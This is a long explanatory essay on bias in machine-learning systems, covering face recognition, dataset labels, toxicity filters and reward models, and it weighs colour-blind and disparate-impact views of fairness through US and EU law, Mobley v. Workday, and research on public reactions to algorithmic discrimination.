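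In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, which identify people rather than guess their sex. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such large gap between Asian and white faces. The institute had not examined the causes, but one would expect this pattern if the training pictures were responsible.

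Better algorithms have not eliminated the problem in police work. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software police use to search the national database of custody photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

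The police could have reduced the disparity without new software or new data. According to *The Guardian*, police chiefs ordered forces to raise the cut-off for a possible match, which made the results much less biased. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and the chiefs reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The training pictures may explain why the software confuses some faces more than others, but the police decided how many false matches to accept in exchange for leads.

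Developers also decide how heavily to weigh different mistakes. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software engineer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of a Black friend as gorillas (*Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, The New York Times, 2021). An ordinary accuracy score counts that error the same as mistaking a spaniel for a terrier. After years of failed repairs, Google stopped the program from recognising primates at all. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that it still can't recognise a gorilla. They blame a habit of patching finished models instead of finding out how data, objectives, architecture and training together produced the behaviour.

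### Categories, annotators and filters

Sometimes the problem is the list of possible labels. The builders of ImageNet, a picture database, took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid online workers to match pictures to them. WordNet's nouns for people include slurs and words such as "kleptomaniac". In *Excavating AI* (2019), Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen describe a picture of a child in sunglasses that ImageNet filed under "failure, loser". Collecting more pictures would not have fixed this, because a photograph can't show whether someone is a kleptomaniac.

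Kaiyu Yang and other members of the ImageNet team later reviewed the dataset's 2,832 categories for people. They judged 1,593 offensive or sensitive, and found that a picture could reliably illustrate only 158 of the remaining 1,239 (*Towards Fairer Datasets*, 2020).

Even when the categories are reasonable, the labels depend on who applies them and what those people know. Websites use toxicity classifiers to detect abusive comments, and developers train the classifiers on examples that paid annotators have marked as offensive or not. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that such classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. They also found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English. The tweets were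 the same, so part of the prejudice in the labels came from the instructions.

A biased classifier can then affect what other models learn. Developers of language models automatically filter their web text to remove pages that seem toxic or badly written. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues showing that these filters remove African American English disproportionately often. In major training collections, between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents are in the dialect. Those figures do not measure how much the filters removed, because people may write the dialect less often on web pages than they speak it. But filtering reduces an already small number of examples, which gives a model less chance to learn how the dialect works.

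The same preference can recur in alignment training. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the language model. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower. The annotators, the filter and the reward model may thus all penalise the dialect before the chatbot is finished.

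### Whether a bad choice is just bad data

Defenders of the data view can describe nearly all of this as a fault in the data. They can say that the hospital tool had bad labels, the face programs had too few dark-skinned faces, ImageNet had bad categories, and the language models had missing text. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves write that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", meaning the labels. Yet the summary of a talk by Obermeyer, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, places the same fault in the algorithm's "objective function" (the quantity that training optimises), and both descriptions lead to the same repair.

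When one group has fewer examples than another, the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. If group B makes up 5 per cent of the examples, a developer can multiply its errors by 19 or put 19 copies of each of its records in the training file, and training will minimise the same total. LeCun recommended equalising how often each group appears during training, which fits either description, and the researcher Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this was "also an algorithmic choice".

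The wording still affects what people do next, because someone who hears that the data are biased will probably try to collect more or correct the errors. More spending records would have helped the hospital tool predict spending more precisely, but they would not have helped Black patients. The records had no errors to correct, since the hospital had in fact spent those sums. To fix the tool, a developer had to notice that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

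The wording also affects whom people hold responsible. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing excused designers from examining their own assumptions. The manufacturer of the hospital tool could not equalise American health spending, but it changed the label the tool was trained to predict after outsiders showed it the problem.

But developers' choices do not explain all of the prejudice. Using cost as the label produced racial bias only because American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For image models, Girrbach and colleagues could predict most of the variation in gender bias from the training pictures alone. This leaves a limited role for the training method, although people also chose which pictures to collect.

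A system's purpose can make it unfair even when its training data is unbiased. The newsletter piece *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* asks readers to imagine a lending system built on purely unbiased data. Suppose its owner sells ruinous loans mainly in Black neighbourhoods. A perfectly accurate model would help the owner sell more of them, and no change to the training data would make that fair.

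## The view that a fair system ignores race and sex

Supporters of colour-blindness judge a system by how it treats each person and consider the totals for each group irrelevant. In their view, St George's wronged applicants when its program deducted points for having a non-European name or being a woman. If the school had removed both penalties and scored everyone by the same rule, they would consider the program fair, whatever mix of students it picked.

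### The moral case

The fullest recent statement of the view is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The moral case starts from the claim that people deserve to be treated as individuals. Nobody chooses their race, and race isn't evidence of what a particular applicant can do. On this view, an employer who marks someone down because other people of the same race have done worse is holding that person responsible for how strangers performed. Title VII accordingly protects "any individual". When Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued her employer for discrimination, the Supreme Court held in 2025 that members of majority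 groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

Statistical models are hard to reconcile with this principle, because they all judge people by the outcomes of similar people. Supporters of the principle can answer that an employer learns something about a person from a qualification they earned but not from their race, and that governments have long used race to rank people.

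Because of that record, they regard official racial categories as wrong in themselves, even when meant to help. The slogan comes from Justice John Marshall Harlan, who wrote "Our Constitution is color-blind" in 1896, dissenting from a ruling that allowed segregated railway carriages. A government that hands out benefits by race also has to decide who belongs to which race, and the Office of Legal Counsel calls categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary.

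Supporters also reject equal outcomes as the measure of equal treatment. Groups differ in age, schooling and location, so a fair rule can approve a larger share of one group than of another. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured military veterans for public jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. The Court wrote that the Constitution guarantees "equal laws, not equal results".

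The remaining argument is about incentives. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring process disadvantages some group, so an employer who can be sued over a gap has a strong reason to close it by hiring according to race. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Justice Department sets stage for end of racial hiring quotas* describes employers as facing an "impossible task" because they must test applicants objectively and also make sure that those who pass match the general population.

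The usual example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotions, and white firefighters did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a discrimination suit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a separate opinion that the law puts "a racial thumb on the scales".

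Most of this argument concerns race, but supporters usually extend it to sex. In 1987 Scalia described Title VII as designed to establish "a color-blind and gender-blind workplace". Under the statute, however, an employer may hire by sex where the job genuinely requires it, but never by race.

### What blindness requires of a model

Let *a* stand for an applicant's protected attribute and *x* for everything else the model knows about the applicant. A model *f* ignores the attribute if

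*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′)

for every *x* and every pair of values *a* and *a*′. In words, two applicants who differ only in race or sex get the same score. The simplest way to guarantee this is to withhold *a*, which makes the model blind. In the earlier hiring example, managers hired 450 of 1,000 qualified people. A model that knew only who was qualified would have given all of them 0.45, instead of 0.6 for the men and 0.3 for the women.

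The equation places no limit on how many people from each group pass. Equal selection rates are a different condition:

P(selected | *a*) = P(selected | *a*′)

where P is the share of the group that the model selects. Suppose an employer interviews only people who have worked for five years without a break, and 60 per cent of the male applicants but 42 per cent of the female applicants have done so. The rule satisfies the first equation and fails the second. Supporters of colour-blindness see nothing wrong with it so long as the employer did not choose it in order to keep women out. Other facts about an applicant may also act as proxies, as surnames did at St George's, though how far this defeats blindness in practice is an empirical question.

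The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than the first equation. It treats even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. If a developer trains ten race-blind models, finds them equally accurate, and picks one because it selects the most Black applicants, that choice would be unlawful on this reasoning, even though all ten models satisfy the equation. The strict version of the view therefore requires developers, as well as their models, to ignore race.

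The Supreme Court did not go that far in *Ricci*. It allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares ten models before using any of them could plausibly claim to be doing that.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as when a model scores women lower because they are women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

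The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices held that Title VII also prohibits such "built-in headwinds". The Office of Legal Counsel doubts the finding about intent, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced the written test on the day Title VII took effect. It reads *Griggs* as a case in which the disparity exposed probable discrimination.

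Regulators measure adverse impact with the impact ratio, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the hiring example, managers hired 300 of 1,000 men, a rate of 0.30, and 150 of 1,000 women, a rate of 0.15. The women's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny, so the company would have had to hire 240 women to reach the threshold. For the rule about unbroken employment, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7, so a rule that ignores sex can also fall below it.

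The threshold is only a rule of thumb. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.8, and hiring one fewer woman lowers it to 0.6. A low ratio also doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, with a procedure that shifts the burden of proof from the worker to the employer and back. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, the National Women's Law Center (2026) explains this procedure. The Office of Legal Counsel proposes to make each step harder for workers.

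| Step | The test as the National Women's Law Center describes it | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The worker shows that a practice causes a disparity | The difference must be significant and connected to a particular policy | From the first filing, the worker must give facts showing that this practice, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the gap |
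| The employer justifies the practice | It must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts who will perform well | Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related from the start; only irrational or arbitrary practices fail |
| The worker offers an alternative | Another practice would meet the employer's needs with less unjustified harm | The alternative must work just as well, cost included, and a reasonable doubt favours the employer |

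### How US policy has moved

In June 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." The ruling concerned disparate treatment by universities, but opponents of disparate impact law have since applied the Court's reasoning to employers.

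President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order described disparate impact liability as "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution" (quoted by the law firm KMM, 2026) and aimed to eliminate its use wherever possible.

An order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applied a similar idea to what language models write and draw. It requires federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order criticized a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. It covers government purchases and doesn't regulate hiring software. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the requirements into their contracts.

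The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026 at the request of Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact liability can be used only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. The office took the phrase "colorblind Constitution" from *Allen v. Milligan*, a redistricting case that the Supreme Court had decided a week earlier. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* points out that the principle's extension from redistricting to employment is untested.

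Three weeks later the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). The guidelines on disparate impact were still in place that month, but the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would remove the official source of the 0.8 threshold but would not change the statute.

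The EEOC has also decided to stop collecting the figures that reveal disparities. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers every year. The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the requirement, NPR reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Lucas argued that the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination", according to Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. By contrast, the British commission that investigated St George's had recommended that medical schools start asking applicants about race so that they could check their own selection. An employer can ignore race when it hires and still record it for checks of this kind, though Lucas's objection is that employers who see the figures will act on them.

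### The case against the opinion

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson answered the Office of Legal Counsel in November 2026. They argue in their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), that the office "manufactures a conflict" between Title VII and the Constitution. They argue that Title VII doesn't require racial proportionality and that the office has no evidence that disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

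Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, makes a similar case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race and both sexes. An employer can therefore avoid liability by using job-related criteria, without a quota. She cites a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the test would probably have begun with a presumption in its favour.

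There is little evidence about how common quotas are. New Haven threw out an exam because it feared a lawsuit, so the pressure exists. But the city lost in court, partly because it could not show that it was likely to have been liable for using the exam. One case can't establish how often employers respond this way, and examples of employers who replaced a bad test with a better one don't show that quotas are rare.

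The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, so a rejected applicant can still sue. But if judges adopted its reasoning, applicants whom software screened out would find it very hard to win. Many would struggle to identify the practice that harmed them, because they don't know whether a program scored them or what it measured. An employer could then defend the program as useful for sorting large numbers of applications, without showing that high scorers do the job better.

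The applicant would also need to describe an equally good alternative to a model that only its owner can examine. This can be difficult even for people with full access, as the hospital tool from the previous section shows. Training it on illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected, but the patients selected this way accounted for less of the spending. If a court had applied the office's test and accepted that the purpose was to find expensive patients, the fairer model would not have counted as an equally good alternative.

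A deeper problem is that the office wants to use disparities as evidence of intent, but a model can learn a prejudice that nobody at the company intended. Reuters' sources did not suggest that anyone at Amazon wanted the recruiting tool to mark down the word "women's". Under *Griggs*, the employer would have had to justify the effect of such a penalty regardless of motive. On the office's reading, an employer would risk liability mainly if the tool served no plausible purpose or the employer refused an equally good replacement.

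### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring software depends on a claim of disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and received only rejections, often within minutes. His lawyers alleged that the tools reflect employers' biases and rely on "biased training data", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

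Workday has publicly defended its technology by saying that it "looks only at job qualifications", in a statement quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The company also said that it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. This second claim is about outcomes, and checking it would require knowing or estimating which applicants belong to those groups.

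Judge Rita Lin has let most of the claims continue. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that, although Workday does not make the hiring decisions, she accepted that it could be liable as an "agent" to which employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Her order of 22 June 2026 left the case as follows.

| Claim | Status |
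|---|---|
| Disparate impact on Black applicants and on women | Continues |
| Disparate impact on applicants aged 40 or over | Continues; more than 15,000 people have joined |
| Disability discrimination, including through proxies such as gaps in employment | Continues |
| Claims under California's employment discrimination law | Continue, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from California |
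| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed on procedural grounds |
| Workday's liability as an employer, for using the tools in its own hiring | Dismissed |

The parties are now arguing over whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed a nationwide class and asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

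Workday argues that the case combines three features that two companies built from different data and that each customer switches on and configures separately. It says there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, because people join such a lawsuit after employers have turned them down. Testing whether the features made rejection more likely would require comparing rejection rates among all applicants.

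The plaintiffs have trouble getting the evidence for such a comparison. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's stricter tests, these gaps would count against a plaintiff. The race and sex claims under Title VII are most at risk, since the office's opinion expressly excludes age discrimination and concerns federal law, not California's.

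### Colorado and Europe

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies objected, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May, before the law took effect, legislators repealed it and passed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) gives the history.

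The replacement applies when software "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Businesses must tell people when they use such software. After an adverse decision, they must explain the software's part in it and let the person correct errors and ask for human review. Developers must document their systems' training data and limitations. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) lists the replacement's five main components, and the old duty to prevent discrimination is not among them. A rejected applicant may learn more about the decision than before, but someone who wants to challenge a disparity between groups will probably have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

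European Union law forbids both kinds of discrimination, which it calls direct and indirect. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even where statistics supported the difference. The ruling in effect requires insurers to ignore sex when setting premiums. But the same court had held in 1986 that a German department store might be discriminating against women by excluding part-time workers from its pension scheme, and that the store had to show the rule served a real business need. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 likewise requires an employer to show that a neutral rule with unequal effects pursues a legitimate aim by "appropriate and necessary" means. This standard is much stricter than that of the Office of Legal Counsel, which accepts a reasonable business purpose.

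European legislators also disagree with Lucas about data. EU privacy law normally restricts the use of information about racial or ethnic origin, though not about sex. The AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, who need such information to detect and correct bias. They may use it only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception doesn't supply the data, so a developer in France, where official statistics largely leave race out, may have nothing to test with.

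## The view that claims of neutrality conceal racial and gender hierarchy

Supporters of colour-blindness can accept a rule that limits interviews to people with five years of unbroken work, even if a smaller share of women than men qualify. Their critics think inequality now persists mostly through such rules. Women take more career breaks because families and employers have long expected them to look after children, and the rule makes those breaks a reason not to interview them, without mentioning sex.

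Holders of this view contrast seemingly neutral rules with open discrimination, such as the Jim Crow laws of the American South, which explicitly excluded people by race in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Legislators and courts have since abolished those laws, but the people those laws kept out of jobs, schools and neighbourhoods often passed the disadvantage on to their children. Rules based on postcodes, credit histories and arrest records then count that disadvantage against the children. When a computer applies such a rule, the decision looks objective and is harder to challenge, because the rejected applicant has no prejudiced recruiter to accuse and the company can truthfully say that race was never an input.

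### Four frames of colour-blind racism

In *Racism without Racists* (2003), the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva described how people defend racial inequality without speaking ill of any race. He called this ideology colour-blind racism and identified four "frames", or habitual explanations that make inequality seem reasonable. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) applies his account to research on fair algorithms.

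Abstract liberalism means appealing to equal opportunity, merit or individual choice without asking who had opportunities in the past. Watson-Daniels expects this appeal to change the questions researchers ask. They may begin by asking how to stop a healthcare algorithm from discriminating against Black patients, and end up debating whether an algorithm that takes account of race is unfair to white patients.

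Naturalization means treating inequality as the way things are. People do this when they attribute segregated neighbourhoods to a natural wish to live among one's own kind and forget the housing policies that segregated them. A developer does something similar by treating arrests as a plain measure of crime. Watson-Daniels points out that a model trained on rearrests is likely to reflect how heavily the police patrol Black and brown communities.

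Cultural racism means blaming inequality on a group's supposedly inferior culture, as earlier racists blamed it on biology. In the case of the hospital tool that predicted spending, Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients. Someone who reasons this way would conclude that Black families neglect their health, without asking how doctors had treated them.

Minimization is the view that racism exists but no longer affects people's lives very much. A researcher might accept that a lender's old records reflect segregation but assume that last year's records are unaffected by racism. Watson-Daniels also objects to researchers who write "bias" instead of "racism" when racism is the only kind of bias that motivated their study.

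People can use all four frames without any ill will, so someone looking for racists will miss most of what Bonilla-Silva describes. His evidence is about how Americans talk, and he found the frames mainly among white Americans. It doesn't measure how much of any disparity that talk sustains.

### The New Jim Code and search engines

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin applied the argument to technology in *Race After Technology* (2019). She uses the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequalities even though people promote and regard them as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of the past. The phrase echoes *The New Jim Crow*, a book that describes mass imprisonment in the United States as a successor to the Jim Crow laws.

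One of her examples is Beauty.AI, a 2016 beauty contest whose organisers advertised a jury of robots. About 6,000 people sent in photographs. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, and only one had dark skin. Nobody had programmed the software to prefer light skin, and the promise of an impartial judge was part of the contest's appeal.

Benjamin's idea covers robots, search engines and risk scores, and Watson-Daniels admits that scientists find it hard to turn into specific studies. But one can check the claim "more objective than the past" case by case. The St George's program fits the description well, since Franglen wanted it to make selection more consistent. A program that did reduce a disparity would not fit.

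The information scholar Safiya Noble made a related argument about Google in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). When she searched for "black girls" in 2011, the top result was a pornographic site. Noble attributes this to commerce, since Google earns its money from advertising and its rankings reflect links, clicks and businesses' efforts to appear near the top. Yet users tend to trust the rankings as they would trust a librarian. Google later changed the results for that search, which Noble takes as a sign that the company had more control over them than it suggested.

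Her evidence consists mostly of individual searches that she and others recorded, so it shows that such results appeared but not how common they were. Separate experimental evidence supports the claim that results like these influence the people who see them. According to The Swaddle, researchers found in a study published in *PNAS* that exposure to gender bias in algorithms' output "leads people to think and act in ways that reinforce societal inequality".

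### Race as a column in a spreadsheet

To check a model for racial disparity, a developer usually needs a data column recording each person's race. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue that such a column makes race look like a fixed property of a person, like height. They follow sociologists who regard race as a social construction. People drew up racial categories at particular times for particular purposes, including slavery and colonial rule, and could have drawn them differently. The categories still have real effects because people and institutions act on them.

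The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness began in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Both the journalists and the company that made COMPAS relied on records from Broward County, Florida. The county classed defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other, which made Hispanic a race, although the US census treated it as an ethnicity. One of the journalists, Jeff Larson, told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified people. Some police forces ask people their race, some copy it from another record, and some rely on what an officer sees. The sociologist Pamela Oliver notes that one person's race can change from record to record within a jurisdiction.

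The right method depends on what a researcher wants to know. An officer's impression of a person's race is probably the best measure for a study of whom officers stop, and a poor one for a study of family wealth. At St George's, the program penalised people for their surnames and places of birth, so investigators would have learned little from self-reported race about how it treated a Black applicant with an English surname. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided the problem in *Gender Shades* by grouping faces by skin tone, because they considered racial labels too unstable.

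Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed a more radical solution, in which a program would infer race-like categories from patterns such as residential segregation and use them instead of the official ones. Hanna and colleagues reject this because a category based on where people live may be of little use in a study of courts or schools. They also argue that users would still read the new categories as race, just as customers of ancestry-testing companies read their results as race despite geneticists' warnings.

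Watson-Daniels reports a similar complaint that fairness researchers often reduce intersectionality to comparing a model's results across subgroups, then worry about how many subgroups a computer can handle and overlook the discrimination Black women faced. Black feminists and legal scholars had developed the idea because earlier legal cases about Black men or white women did not capture that discrimination.

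### Can a model be objective?

An older argument in the philosophy of science underlies these complaints. In her essay "Situated Knowledges" (1988), Donna Haraway argued that every observer sees the world from a particular position, with a body, training, instruments and interests that make some things easy to notice and others hard. She called the pretence of seeing everything from no position "the god trick". She still held that some accounts are better than others, and that people earn trust by stating the position they see from and taking responsibility for what they claim to see.

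Sandra Harding held that research should start from the lives of people at the bottom of a hierarchy, since people at the top have less reason to notice what keeps them there. She called this "strong objectivity" because it requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence.

Joy Buolamwini, for example, began studying face software after a program failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Being Black helped her notice what to test, but the measured error rates, which other people could check, established the result. Belonging to a disadvantaged group doesn't guarantee such insight, and Harding never said it did. Watson-Daniels likewise warns against assuming that any researcher from a racial minority is an expert on racism.

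Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher, applies this tradition to machine learning in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* Many people accept that values affect which data developers collect and how users act on a score, but think the learning in between is pure mathematics. Johnson disagrees. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any finite set of data fits many different models, which disagree about new cases.
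2. A developer therefore needs some reason beyond the data to prefer one model.
3. Models make mistakes, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.
4. Choosing among models and weighing mistakes both involve values.
5. So learning from data cannot be free of values.

The first premise is mathematical. Suppose every successful employee in a company's records had both a certificate and five years of unbroken work, and every unsuccessful employee had neither. A rule based only on the certificate fits the records perfectly, and so does a rule based only on unbroken work. The two rules give different results for a woman who has the certificate but took two years off with a baby. The company can't tell from its existing records which rule is right about people like her, though it could find out by hiring them and seeing how they did.

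Simple arithmetic supports the premise about mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant would do the job well, *R* the cost of rejecting a good applicant and *H* the cost of hiring a bad one. Rejecting the applicant has an expected cost of *pR*, and hiring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. The employer should hire when rejecting would cost more, which is when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *R*)

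If hiring a bad candidate and rejecting a good one are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a bad hire is four times as bad, the cut-off rises to 0.8, and if rejecting a good candidate is four times as bad, it falls to 0.2. An employer who leaves the cut-off at 0.5 has therefore judged the two mistakes equally bad, perhaps without realising it.

In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A developer could likewise deliver scores and let the employer choose the cut-off. But to produce those scores, the developer must already have chosen a label and a measure of error. The hospital tool's scores depended on the choice to predict cost rather than illness, which was made before any hospital decided whom to enrol.

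The fourth premise is the weakest, because "values" can include preferences that are hardly political, such as preferring the simpler of two models. Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that even a preference for simplicity can have political effects, for instance by encouraging scientists to overlook differences between people. This happens when developers use one medical model for a disease that develops differently in women and men, but choosing a simpler model doesn't necessarily have this effect.

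If the argument succeeds, a company can't truthfully say that its program reflects no values. It doesn't follow that the values favour men or white people, since a developer could equally choose a model because it treats women better. To show that a particular system upholds a hierarchy, critics need evidence about that system.

### Do people object less when a computer discriminates?

Psychologists have tested the claim that automation makes discrimination less likely to be challenged. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, bases most of its experiments on Amazon's recruiting tool. In the typical version, participants read that a technology company hired almost no women because the screener of its applications gave women fewer stars than men. Half the participants read that the screener was a personnel specialist,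 and half read that it was an algorithm.

| Study | Participants | Reaction | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 Americans | Belief that prejudice motivated the screener (0–100) | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 804 Americans | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| 3 | 482 Americans | Outrage at the company after learning of the discrimination (0–100) | 64.5 | 60.2 (difference not significant) |
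| 4 | 241 Americans | Negative view of a company that hired few women (0–100) | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| 4 | The same 241 | Positive view of a company that hired many women (0–100) | 41.9 | 50.8 |
| 5 | 206 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 |

Participants still objected to the algorithm, but less strongly. The first 240 people in Study 2 showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and found a significant difference in the larger sample. Five further experiments, covering discrimination by race, age and sex, all found less outrage at the algorithm. The gap ranged from 0.80 standard deviations in a group of 122 people to 0.26 among 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. The 0.26 figure is probably more reliable.

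The results for the company are less clear. In Study 3, participants disliked the use of an algorithm even before they heard about any discrimination. Their outrage then rose less than it did for the human screener but ended at about the same level. In another study, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

Bigman and colleagues think people feel less outrage at a discriminating algorithm than at a person because they see less prejudice in a machine. When participants were told that programmers at a notoriously sexist firm had written the algorithm, outrage was 5.83 on the seven-point scale, almost the same as the 5.85 for the human screener. It fell to 4.96 when the programmers worked at an egalitarian firm. But in a later experiment, describing the algorithm as humanlike made it seem more prejudiced without increasing outrage. The gap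 in outrage between human and algorithm was widest among the Norwegian workers who rated their knowledge of AI highest, so ignorance of AI doesn't explain it.

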